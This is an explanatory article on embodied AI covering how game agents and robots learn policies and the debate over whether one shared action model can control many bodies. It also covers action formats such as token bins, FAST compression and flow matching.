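# Embodied AI, from game agents to robots, and the case for one shared action model

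## How an embodied agent perceives, decides and acts

Embodied AI studies agents with a body, which perceive a world and act to change it. That world may be physical, as for a robot in a kitchen, or virtual, as for a character in a video game. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) includes wearable devices but excludes robots that a person controls remotely, while *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes both simulated agents and deployed robots. Researchers have mostly trained a separate controller for each body, and often for each task. Some now argue that one large pretrained network, a shared action model, should produce the actions for game characters, simulated robots and real machines.

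### The same loop in a game and in a kitchen

In Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a world made of blocks, an agent might have the goal of fetching wood. It receives the screen image, turns the view with the mouse until a tree appears, holds down a key to walk towards it, and keeps the mouse button pressed against the trunk until a block of wood comes loose.

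*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes a robot arm on a mobile base that is asked to find a red cup and bring it to the dining table. The robot searches its camera images for the cup, grips it, carries it to the table and sets it down. It looks again between these stages because a grasp can go exactly as commanded and still miss. In one case, the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf after a grasp that seemed to succeed. The cup's handle had hidden the point that the gripper aimed for, so the robot looks from another side and tries a different grasp.

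Both agents repeat one cycle: observe, choose an action, carry it out, observe the result. The rule that does the choosing is the policy, usually a neural network, and a short expression describes it:

π(a | o, g, e)

- π is the policy.
- a is the next action. In Minecraft this is a set of key presses and a mouse movement; for the arm it might be a new position and rotation for the gripper and how far to open it.
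- o is the record of observations up to the present moment, such as screen images, or camera images together with the angles of the robot's joints.
- g is the goal.
- e is the embodiment, meaning the particular body with its sensors and its possible actions.

The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that the policy assigns to action a, given what the agent has observed, what it should achieve and which body it has. If the user asks for the blue cup instead, g changes and so does the right action, even though the camera images are the same. If a four-legged robot replaces the arm, e changes and the arm's commands no longer apply.

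The policy needs a record of observations because a single image rarely shows everything that matters. *Physical AI* describes this with two further expressions, in which x is the true state of the body and its surroundings, and e is the body. The agent never receives x directly. Each new observation o follows p(o | x, e), and after an action a, the new state x′ follows p(x′ | x, a, e). The body therefore affects what the agent can observe, which actions exist, and what happens when the agent takes one. A model that serves many bodies has to handle all three kinds of variation, so learning a new set of commands is not enough.

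An action in this sense is only a command, which another system carries out. When the Minecraft agent presses the key for "forward", the game engine moves the character. On a robot, a low-level controller turns a target for the gripper into motor commands or keeps a humanoid balanced. This controller runs in its own fast loop. In Helix 02, a humanoid control system from the company Figure AI, whole-body control runs 1,000 times a second beneath a policy that runs 200 times a second.

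### How a policy learns

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. One widely used collection holds 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors, with their key presses and mouse movements stored beside the video. Training raises π(a | o, g, e) for the action the player took at each moment. The method needs no reward and no risky experiments, but copying alone does not train the network to find better strategies than those in the recordings.

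In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a 2022 experiment by Rudin and colleagues, who trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots in parallel. The policy learned to walk over uneven ground in about twenty minutes.

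Most large policies now start from a model pretrained on broad data, which is then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The best-known example in robotics is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which is pretrained on images and text and then fine-tuned on robot data to output actions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google built the first VLA, RT-2, in 2023. To supply the robot data, workers steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. RT-2 took a camera image and an instruction and output a row of numbers specifying where the gripper should go. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. RT-2 could move a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift although she appeared nowhere in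 the robot data, so its knowledge of her must have come from pretraining.

A world model instead predicts what the agent will observe next if it takes a given action. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used one to train a Minecraft agent called Dreamer 4. They pretrained the world model on the contractors' recordings, added a policy by behaviour cloning, and then improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions. The agent never interacted with the real game during training. For comparison, they fine-tuned Gemma 3, a pretrained image-and-text model, by behaviour cloning on the same recordings, much as one would build a VLA. Dreamer 4 crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games, compared with 11% for the fine-tuned Gemma 3.

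The people who built the winning agent ran this comparison, and it covers only one game. Still, it suggests that practice improves on copying alone, even when the agent practises in a learned simulation of the world. Hafner and colleagues ruled out interaction with the real game because they had robots in mind. With a real robot, it is hard to keep a half-trained machine safe, reset the scene after each attempt and supply rewards in real time.

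### Problems that games and robots share

Much of the difficulty of the two errands, such as having to find things, has little to do with whether the world is real. *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its game-playing agent of that name, compares the agent with people in games that were new to both. The people were more likely to fail by running out of time, and the agent by exploring badly. A sensible search order, such as trying the drawer before the cabinet, might carry over from one body to another if the new body can reach and open both.

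Embodied agents also need memory. The wood-gatherer has to remember where it last saw trees, and the robot has to distinguish having grasped the cup from still holding it. SIMA 2 keeps only a fairly short history because a longer one would slow its responses. Google DeepMind (2026) lists memory, continual learning and planning over weeks or longer among the abilities an agent needs in EVE Online, a space game with thousands of simultaneous players.

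Finishing long tasks depends largely on recovering from mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty dependent steps in only about 36% of attempts, unless it can notice and repair its errors. Dreamer 4's success rate shows the same decline. It was over 90% at each stage up to the stone pickaxe, 29% at the iron pickaxe, and 0.7% at the diamond, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Robots are just starting to chain several interdependent tasks, and the first reports are demonstrations by single companies, such as the hour of laundry-room work that Dyna Robotics reports for its Dyna-2.1 model.

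### Problems that only physical agents face

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, identify time as the main difference between operating software and acting in the physical world, because a screen often changes slowly while the world keeps moving. Time matters a great deal, but there are other differences.

A camera cannot measure contact, so a robot that relies on vision alone struggles to push a plug into a socket reliably. Whether a grasp holds depends on mass, friction, stiffness and force. People correct their grip by touch within tens of milliseconds, but many robot policies have no touch input to learn from, and recordings of touch are the scarcest kind of robot data.

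A robot must also decide quickly, because its surroundings keep changing while its model computes. Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and compute the next chunk when it runs out. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) calculates that a robot that executes twenty actions a second and waits 150 milliseconds for its model stands still for three steps after every eight. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes a method that keeps such a robot moving smoothly while its model computes. General-purpose models are far slower, taking from several seconds to forty for one decision. Games run in real time too, and SIMA 2's developers chose a small, fast model for that reason. In a simulator, though, an experimenter can pause the world while the model computes.

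A program can return a simulated world to its starting state at once, but in a real scene a person, or a robot running another skill, has to put every object back. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, point out a less obvious problem: if a reset fails and nobody notices, the next trial starts from the wrong state and enters the training data under the wrong label. Some outcomes, such as a spilled chemical or a broken part, can't be reset.

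A robot's sensors and body are also unreliable. A game hides what is behind a wall, but the picture it shows is exact. A robot's measurements contain noise, delay and calibration errors. Its motors heat up and its battery voltage drops, so the same command can produce a weaker movement in the afternoon than in the morning. Cui and colleagues (2026) tested eight VLAs on simulated tasks, changing only the hardware and its set-up, such as the camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the most severe settings, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. These settings were deliberately harsh, so the result measures sensitivity to hardware changes rather than the failure rate of working robots.

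All of this makes robot data slow to collect. DROID, a robot dataset, contains 76,000 recorded movements, or about 350 hours, and took 50 people on three continents a year to gather. OpenAI trained an earlier Minecraft agent on 270,000 hours of gameplay video from YouTube, using software to infer the key presses. This difference in quantity is a large part of the appeal of learning from games, though it is not yet clear how much game data helps robots.

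### From test worlds to a common model

Researchers first used games and simulators as inexpensive test worlds. Bellemare and colleagues published a suite of Atari games for this purpose in 2013, which led to breakthroughs in reinforcement learning. StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Minecraft followed, while physics simulators such as MuJoCo served robotics. Robots, meanwhile, learned from their own recorded data. Early game agents and robots were trained from scratch and largely failed outside their training settings. From about 2022, researchers tried to join the two lines of work. That year, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on Atari games, robot-arm data and much else. Pretrained image-and-text models then gave game agents and robots a common starting point. Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA, the predecessor of SIMA 2, as a shift from mastering individual games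 to building one agent that follows instructions in many of them. SIMA 2's developers name robotics as an eventual use.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The phrase "one model for embodied AI" can refer to any of three claims, and proving one does not prove another. In the notation above, the claims differ in which bodies e can represent and in how the policy gets information about e.

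The most modest claim is that one model can serve many robots. Here e can be an arm, a wheeled base or a legged machine, and the network trains on recordings from all of them. The test is to compare a model trained on the pooled data with models trained on each robot alone, and see whether pooling helps, hurts or makes no difference.

The claim that one model can serve both games and robots is bolder. *Position Paper* (Huang, Wake and colleagues, 2024) gave an early version of it, presenting a model pretrained on robotics, gaming and healthcare data as a step towards general-purpose agents. Success across many robots or across many games does not establish the claim, since robot arms have much more in common with one another than with a keyboard. SIMA 2, trained only in games and research simulators, found its way around photorealistic scenes that another model had generated, and its developers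 suggest that the physical world could eventually follow, but the test did not include a robot. To support the claim, a robot would have to perform better with a model trained on game data than with an otherwise identical model trained without it.

The broadest claim is that a general-purpose model, meaning a large language model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude that also reads images, can control any body through a suitable interface. Aggarwal and Welleck propose software that shows the surroundings on a screen and offers controls, so that a model able to operate a computer can operate the body too. Their own formula for the policy has no separate symbol for the embodiment. The software stands in for the body, and the model learns about it from written instructions. Using one agent design with different software for each contest, they came first, second, third and sixth in four competitions.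 The contests involved navigating 3D scenes and marking objects in scans and videos, with no physical arm to move. In the marking tasks, specialised segmentation models inside the software drew the outlines.

More direct tests of the claim came in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 issued low-level robot commands with their weights fixed. Dong and colleagues caution that these tests do not establish whether the models had seen robot data in training. If they had, a high score would still show that a general-purpose model can control a robot, but not that the skill came from games or text. The score also depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model observations and tools and carries out its commands. To separate the effects of the model and the harness, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

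## The arguments for and against one shared model

### The case for sharing

Every embodied agent observes, chooses and acts, so perhaps one network could learn to do this everywhere. Huang and colleagues support this idea with history. In 1970, Marvin Minsky's group at MIT built a robot that looked at a structure of blocks and assembled a copy. Observation, planning and manipulation each proved so difficult that AI split into subfields, and Huang and colleagues think this division went too far. They propose a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that takes in images, language and past actions and can output either a fine movement or a plan in words. They intend it for both physical and virtual worlds.

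Jim Fan, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a related idea in a 2023 talk. His "foundation agent" would learn many skills across many bodies and simulated worlds, until it could handle the physical world as another variation of them.

However, two tasks can fit the same formula without having much reason to share weights. Chess and tennis both fit π(a | o, g, e), but few people expect practice at one to help with the other. The argument for sharing weights is stronger when two tasks share a part that is hard to learn, such as finding an object in a cluttered room.

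A more practical argument for a shared model is that robot data is scarce. Simulated data is nearly unlimited by comparison, as Sandy Huang of Google DeepMind noted in her talk *From agility to language understanding* (2025). Ordinary images, video and text are more plentiful still. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), such data can teach a model what objects are, where they are and in what order people do things, but it is only weakly connected to the commands a robot must execute. Game recordings have an advantage because they can include the player's key presses, which are real actions with visible results, although they are not robot commands.

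Many supporters also cite "The Bitter Lesson," a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in their own knowledge of the problem, but general methods that relied on search, learning and growing computing power later overtook them. Supporters argue by analogy that large networks that learn from everything should eventually outperform controllers that engineers design for one robot at a time.

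Sutton's lesson is about methods, however, and has little bearing on how many models there should be. A company could follow it fully by training a separate large network for each of its robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) also disputes the history, arguing that the famous successes of learning relied on input that people had carefully prepared. Speech recognisers receive sound already cut into short frames and split into frequency bands. The vision networks he describes have a built-in structure that treats a cat in one corner of an image like a cat in another, and language models receive text as word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most of the success in these cases still came from learning, so they don't refute Sutton, but someone who wants a network to "learn from everything" must still decide what it receives.

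Aggarwal and Welleck go furthest and forecast that embodied AI will converge on one general model, as computer use did. They write that two years ago, models could not click reliably on a small target, so developers added overlays to mark possible targets, or a separate model to find the right spot. Now the same model that writes code also writes click coordinates as ordinary text. They expect the action heads on most of today's VLAs to disappear in the same way.

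Aggarwal and Welleck ran a small test of this. They trained Qwen3.5, an image-and-text model with 9 billion parameters, to write actions as text, using 1,000 demonstrations of two gift-box tasks for a pair of simulated robot arms. They trained π0.5, an established VLA with an action head, on the same demonstrations. Over 1,000 new instances, Qwen3.5 succeeded in 56% of attempts and π0.5 in 59%, a gap small enough to be chance. So a standard model can learn to control two arms without special parts. Whether it can do so while keeping all its other skills is a separate question. They add that a humanoid has many more motors, and that writing out a command for each as text would slow the model down.

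The analogy with computer use has a weak point. Software can provide the exact position of every button, so a model can practice clicking endlessly, but the physical world doesn't provide the positions of objects. Aggarwal and Welleck answer that a simulator can. Their forecast therefore depends on simulators being good enough, and several of the critics below deny that they are.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, also hopes for a single model. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he would like the best model for office work to also be the best robot model, and called himself "extremely biased". He expects much of the benefit to go from robotics to everything else. He argued that training a model to predict video doesn't teach it which details matter, whereas training it to complete a task does.

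### Bodies differ, and pooling can hurt

A two-fingered gripper and a four-legged robot need different commands, and even two similar arms may respond differently to the same command. A network trained on all of them can become worse at controlling each. Researchers call this negative transfer, which happens when training on some tasks or bodies hurts performance on another.

Suppose two robot arms are each 5 centimetres from a cup. One unit of command moves the first arm 1 centimetre and the second 2.5 centimetres, so the right commands are 5 and 2 respectively. If a network cannot tell which arm it is controlling, and it learns from equal amounts of data from each by minimising squared error, it will output the average, 3.5, for both. The first arm then stops short and the second overshoots. Negative transfer can also occur when a network is too small for everything it has to learn, so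 that improving at one task makes it worse at another.

A simplified calculation, which serves only as an illustration, shows when pooling is worth it. Imagine that a policy has to learn a single number, such as how far to close the gripper around a certain cup. There are n demonstrations on the robot's own body, each with random noise of variance σ². There are also N demonstrations on other bodies, with the same noise, but for those bodies the right number differs by δ. Averaging the demonstrations gives these expected squared errors:

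- Own data only: σ²/n
- All data pooled: σ²/(n + N) + (N/(n + N))²δ²

The first part of the pooled error comes from noise and shrinks as data accumulates. The second part is a bias, because most of the data describes somebody else's gripper. Pooling wins when δ² is smaller than σ²(1/n + 1/N). With σ² = 1 and N = 10,000, the results are:

| Own demonstrations (n) | Error with own data only | Pooled error if δ = 0.05 | Pooling wins if δ is below |
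|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | about 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | about 0.014 |

For the same difference between bodies, pooling cuts the robot's error to a quarter when it has 100 demonstrations of its own, but makes the error almost seven times as large when it has 10,000. Collecting more data from other bodies does not solve the problem, because the pooled error approaches δ² as N grows. Pooling should therefore help most with new or rare robots and least with a robot that already has a large dataset. Experiments on real robots have produced both gains and losses.

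The usual reply is that pooling does not have to give every demonstration the same weight. With equal weights and n = 100, the other bodies supply 99% of the answer. If δ is 0.2, the error is 0.010 with the robot's own data alone, 0.039 with equal weights, and 0.008 if the robot's own average gets a weight of 80% and the other bodies' average gets 20%. Fine-tuning is similar in that training starts from what all the bodies have in common and then moves towards the robot's own data. Too little fine-tuning leaves the bias in place, and too much loses what the other bodies contributed. Because engineers do not know δ in advance, they have to find the right amount by testing on the robot.

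Giving the model a label for its body, the e in π(a | o, g, e), removes the confusion between the two arms. The network can output 5 for one arm and 2 for the other while using the same weights to find the cup for both. This works because some parts of the problem are the same for both bodies and others differ. In the one-number example, adding a label would leave the bodies nothing to share. A label also doesn't help with a body not seen in training, unless it describes that body in terms the network has already learned, such as the number and length of its joints.

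The objection about bodies is therefore partly right. It gives a good reason to expect losses at the level of motor commands, but a much weaker reason to expect them in recognising objects or deciding what to do next. Two bodies are also not necessarily similar just because both belong to robots. A reader of one of Levine's essays commented that a robot hand with jointed fingers has more in common with a human hand than with a two-fingered gripper. If so, video of people could be better training data for the jointed hand than recordings from other robots.

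### Games carry no touch or force

Brooks wrote his essay against companies such as Figure and Tesla, which hope to teach humanoids manual skills from video of people at work. His argument applies even more strongly to games, because video at least shows a real hand pressing on a real object, while a Minecraft player breaks wood and stone with the same mouse button.

Brooks argues that learning systems for sound and images could build on long-established ways to record, store and transmit them, but that no comparable technology exists for touch. He says the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including some 1,000 in each fingertip. He cites two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about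 four times as long. Brooks concluded in 2025 that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

The films also partly support the other side, because the woman did light the match, though slowly. Sight and a coarse sense of force were enough, although she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, which is more than many robots can do. Many useful jobs need even less. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, explains that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts with hands that only open and close, a precision of one to three centimetres and no sense of touch, since a camera can show whether the grasp is good.

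Researchers have also started to collect the missing data. Brooks himself praises a device from MIT that fixes a robot hand beside a person's hand. The person moves the robot's fingers and feels resistance at the joints, while sensors record what the robot hand touches. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that companies now hire people to do everyday tasks in gloves or exoskeletons that record their movements in detail.

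The objection does limit what games can teach. A model cannot learn from Minecraft how hard to squeeze a paper cup. But it could learn about touch from robots and about searching a building from games, as long as training on one does not make it worse at the other. Supporters of one shared model have no good answer to Brooks if they expect games to replace robot data for delicate work, but their case does not require that.

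Brooks also has doubts about policies in general. He suspects that people handle objects by following a plan and adjusting it by touch, and that a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to an action cannot capture this. That is a problem for the simplest policies, but a policy that also receives past observations can, in principle, keep track of where it is in a plan, although training won't necessarily produce one that does.

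### Substitute data may teach the wrong thing

A model may learn the wrong lesson from substitute data even when the data contains the right kind of information. Levine's *Sporks of AGI* (2025) compares simulators, videos of people and hand-held grippers to a spork, which does the work of a spoon and a fork but neither very well. Substitute data helps with a behaviour only if the substitute can show it, the real robot can perform it and the model does not treat the two settings as separate. Levine argues that this overlap shrinks as models improve, because a stronger model is better at telling the substitute from the real thing. Engineers can hide the difference, for instance by painting a robot gripper over the person's hand in a video, but this withholds information from the model and weakens the ability that made it worth using. He concludes that substitute data should supplement real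 robot data and cannot replace it.

In the interview with Patel, Levine applied the same reasoning to games. A pilot in a flight simulator knows the purpose is to fly a real aircraft, and so pays attention to whatever will carry over. A model trained on several kinds of data has no such purpose and just learns to do well on each. Levine compared it to someone who sets out to win a video game with aeroplanes in it and later finds himself in a real cockpit. The game would not be useless, he said, but it would not be the same thing. In his view, a model needs a good grounding in real data before it can make proper use of simulation.

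One reader of the essay replied that most of a tennis player's skill comes from drills, which are themselves a substitute for matches. What matters, on this view, is how much of the real thing a robot needs, and on that point the evidence has moved since 2025. The roboticist Eric Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, writes that he used to think household robots would require millions of hours of remote-controlled robot data from customers' homes. He now believes that a model can acquire broad skill from other sources and needs only a small amount of data from the particular robot. First those sources were other robots, then hand-held grippers, and by 2026 video filmed from a person's own viewpoint. A typical company's training collection in 2026, by his rough count, contains:

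- millions of hours of first-person video
- hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers
- tens of thousands of hours of remote-controlled robots, sometimes of several types
- a few hours of high-quality demonstrations on the particular robot

Real robots thus supply about one hour of data in a hundred. This is a serious problem for a strong reading of Levine's argument, but it fits his weaker conclusion, since on this account every company still uses some robot data. Jang's list does not include games. His evidence concerns video of human hands doing real work, which is a much closer substitute for robot data than keyboard and mouse input.

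*SimScale* (2026) challenges Levine more directly. It starts from one human demonstration and uses AI agents to generate many simulated versions of a task. *SimScale* increased the number of simulated objects from 10 to 160 and the number of recorded movements per task from 1,000 to 16,000. Policies trained only on this simulated data reached success rates above 96% on three tasks with a real robot. Substitute data can therefore be sufficient by itself when it is generated for the task. Data from a commercial game is different because the game's makers wrote its physics to entertain. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, takes a position in between and holds that simulation works best for pretraining, followed by fine-tuning on data that closely matches the robot and the task.

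### Engineering may close the data gap sooner

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts Sutton's lesson and expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually. His disagreement is about when. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, sets out the arithmetic:

- A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that train a large image-and-text model.
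- The largest set of remote-controlled robot data that he knew of held about one year.
- At a rate of one year of data per year, a robot dataset of the same size would take 100,000 years to collect.

He doubts that substitutes can fill the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot recover exact finger movements from a flat image. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly but badly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make the gripper drop a glass of water.

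Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now by combining learning with conventional engineering. The conventional part uses separate modules for tasks such as planning a movement, which engineers can test and repair one at a time. The working robots then collect data that improves them and prepares them for related tasks. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. It later used that data to teach machines to stack parcels.

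The figure of 100,000 years measures the gap but is a poor forecast, because it holds only if data is collected at a constant rate. If the amount of data collected doubled every year from one year's worth, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth after 17 years. Goldberg's own remedy also depends on growth, since closing the gap at Ambi's average of 5.5 years of data per year would take about 18,000 years. All of that data would also be about parcels.

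The calculation also assumes that a robot must learn everything from robot data. Jang's millions of hours of first-person video amount to between 100 and 1,000 years, most of it without robot commands, and he considers such collections enough to start rapid progress. A general-purpose model has already trained on the 100,000 years of text and images. If it can use that knowledge to control a robot, the remaining gap is much smaller. Jang observed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were starting to perform robot tasks competently. Goldberg, Brooks and Levine all wrote before those models existed. The results from *SimScale* also show that simulating manipulation is less hopeless than Goldberg feared, although *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* still lists contact and materials among the things that simulators get wrong.

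Goldberg's approach is compatible with a shared model. A general-purpose model could decide what to do and leave movement to engineered modules, much as Aggarwal and Welleck's agent left drawing outlines to specialised software. The dispute is then about how much of the work the shared network should do itself.

### What would count for or against each claim

The claim that one model can serve many robots gains support if pooled training beats single-robot training with the same network size, computing budget and fine-tuning. The strongest test uses a robot with plenty of its own data because, by the calculation above, robots with little data should gain from pooling even when bodies differ noticeably. The claim would also gain support if each body added to the training data reduced the number of demonstrations the next new robot needed. If the advantage disappeared as robots accumulated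 their own data, pooling would be a temporary remedy for scarce data. If the pooled model still did worse despite careful fine-tuning and body labels, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

Testing the claim that one model can serve both games and robots requires comparing a robot model trained with game data to one trained without it. Because extra video of almost any kind might help, a third model should be trained with the same number of hours of ordinary video in place of the games. If the model trained with game data still did better, especially at searching, remembering and recovering from mistakes, that would be good evidence that playing games teaches something useful about acting in the world. Ordinary video helping just as much, or a few hours of robot data erasing the advantage, would count against the claim. Few experiments have measured transfer from games to real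 robots.

The broadest claim, that a general-purpose model can control any body, needs tests on bodies that could not have appeared in the model's training data, such as a robot released after the model's developers had finished collecting data. Success on these tests with fixed weights and a single harness would be strong evidence for the claim. Steady improvement from one general model to the next, without any robotics work in between, would be stronger still. The claim would be weakened if specialised robot policies kept a clear lead on fast or delicate tasks while general models improved at everything else. The forecast by Aggarwal and Welleck is harder to refute, because they allow their single model to include robot data in its training and even an action head. Their forecast would be contradicted if companies that had tried to merge their robot models into their general ones kept them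 separate in the long run because the merged model was slower or clumsier.

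## How one model can output actions for different bodies

A gamepad has about a dozen buttons, each pressed or not, and two sticks that can be tilted by any amount in any direction. A robot arm typically takes seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. The Unitree G1 humanoid robot has 29 joints, and each needs its own command. A neural network normally has a fixed number of outputs with fixed meanings, so a shared action model needs a format that can express all of these commands.

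One simple format is a row of numbers long enough for the largest body. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses this format for the VLA of that name, the predecessor of π0.5. Its row has 18 places, enough for two six-joint arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. A single arm fills some of the places, and zeros fill the rest. Because robots also work on different scales, engineers usually rescale each number to a range of about −1 to 1. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which describes VLAs with up to 552 billion parameters, also gives the network the body as an input, the e in π(a | o, g, e), and leaves the unused places out of the training error.

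Padding makes the rows equally long, but the same number can still mean different things on different robots. If the joints come first and the gripper last, the seventh number opens the gripper on a six-joint arm and bends a joint on a seven-joint arm. Many models avoid this by describing how the gripper should move instead of how each joint should bend. "Five centimetres forward" means the same for both arms, and each robot's controller works out the joint angles. This doesn't help with a gamepad or a pair of legs, which have no gripper to move.

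### Actions as tokens

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the sequence can have any length. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used this format for robot commands. It divided the range of each number in a command into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token. Over a range of one metre, each bin is about 3.9 millimetres wide.

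Suppose the gripper should move 63 mm forward, 20 mm left and 105 mm down, without turning and with its fingers fully open. If each movement can lie anywhere between −500 and +500 mm, the forward movement falls into bin 144, because (63 + 500)/3.906 is about 144.1. The robot then decodes each token as the middle of its bin:

| Direction | Intended movement | Bin | Decoded movement |
|---|---|---|---|
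| Forward | 63 mm | 144 | 64.5 mm |
| Left | 20 mm | 133 | 21.5 mm |
| Up | −105 mm | 101 | −103.5 mm |

The whole command is "0 144 133 101 128 128 128 255". The 0 means the task isn't finished, the three 128s mean no rotation (to within half a bin), and the 255 keeps the gripper open. Rounding changes the movement by at most about 2 mm along each axis. A narrower range would make the bins finer but reduce how far the arm could move in one step.

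RT-2 represents robot actions with tokens its pretrained models already had, so it needed no new network parts. One of the two models that Brohan and colleagues used had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, and they used these number tokens for actions. In the other, they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens. Training on robot commands and ordinary web data together helped the robot generalise better than training on robot data alone. When the model controlled a robot, the software let it choose only valid action tokens, so it couldn't answer with a sentence.

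A shared vocabulary lets one network produce both game commands and robot actions. In *An Interactive Agent Foundation Model*, Durante, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) added special tokens for both to the vocabulary of one small model. NitroGen, a later model, uses a common gamepad format for many video games.

Simple bins work badly when commands come quickly. Two arms with 14 numbers per command and 50 commands a second need 700 tokens for one second of movement. Each number hardly changes from one command to the next, so a network can get almost every token right by repeating an earlier one. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a small network that had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As the number of steps per curve increased from 25 to 800, with the curves kept the same, the error rose until the network just repeated its first value.

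FAST compresses a movement before turning it into tokens. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses for images, to describe the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves. A smooth movement needs only a few slow waves, so most of the numbers describing the waves round to zero. A second step merges common combinations of numbers into single tokens. One second of shirt folding with two arms shrinks from 700 tokens to 53. Policies trained with FAST learned to fold shirts and clear a table, while policies trained with simple bins made no progress on either task.

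Pertsch and colleagues also built a universal version from a million one-second movements by many kinds of robots. It performed about as well as versions made for a single dataset, so different arms can share a compressed vocabulary. It also compressed the movements of humanoids and dexterous hands well, but they did not test policies on those bodies.

### Continuous actions and flow matching

An action head avoids rounding by outputting real numbers. The most obvious way to train one is to minimise the squared error, but this makes it average differing demonstrations, as with the two robot arms earlier. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into the obstacle. Direct prediction can still work well when demonstrations mostly agree, and some VLAs use it.

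π0 instead uses flow matching, a method that generates an action by gradually transforming random noise. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a recorded action a and draw random noise ε with the same number of values.
2. Choose a number t between 0 and 1, and mix the two: x = (1 − t)ε + ta. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded action.
3. Give the network x and t, together with the observation, goal and body, and train it to output a − ε, the velocity that leads from the noise to the action.

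To act, the robot's software draws new noise and adds a small step in the direction the network predicts. It then uses the network to predict the velocity at the new point, takes another step, and repeats this until t reaches 1. Black and colleagues print the training target as ε − a, but their rule for generating actions works only with the opposite sign, a − ε, as in *ScaleVLA*.

The 63 mm forward movement from the earlier example shows the arithmetic. On a scale where 500 mm equals 1, it is a = 0.126. If the noise is ε = −0.674, the velocity is 0.126 − (−0.674) = 0.8. With four steps, the number used in *ScaleVLA*, each step adds 0.8/4 = 0.2:

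−0.674 → −0.474 → −0.274 → −0.074 → 0.126

The last value is 63 mm, and it isn't rounded to a bin. A real action head does this for every number in the command at once, and its predictions are not perfect.

The method also handles the obstacle. Let −1 stand for passing on the left and +1 for passing on the right, with equally many demonstrations of each. At the start, the noise contains no information about either side, so the best prediction leads towards the middle. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, a mixture of 0.2 has a 69% chance of having come from a demonstration on the right. At t = 0.8, the same value has a more than 99.9% chance. A well-trained network therefore steers each sample increasingly towards one side. The starting noise determines the side, and samples rarely end up in the middle.

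π0 joins a pretrained image-and-text model with 3 billion parameters to an action head with 300 million. The large part processes the images and instruction once, and only the small part has to run for each of the ten flow-matching steps. On a consumer graphics card, the images and instruction take 46 milliseconds and all ten steps together take 27.

Pertsch and colleagues compared this flow-matching design with a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens. The token version matched the original's performance on a range of real-robot tasks and took a fifth of the computing time to train. But it was much slower to run, at least with the hardware and software of early 2025. It needed about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 for the original, because the full language model had to run again for every token. Some VLAs now train with both kinds of output. *X-Tokenizer*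 (2026) cautions that this helps only if the tokens represent something meaningful about the movement rather than being arbitrary numbers.

### Whether a model needs an action head

Plain text might be enough to represent a robot's actions. *VLA-0* (2025) describes an image-and-text model that writes actions as ordinary numbers, with no new tokens and no changes to the network. It needed a careful training recipe, but on a real robot it outperformed SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model with an action head. LAP, a more recent model, expresses actions in language.

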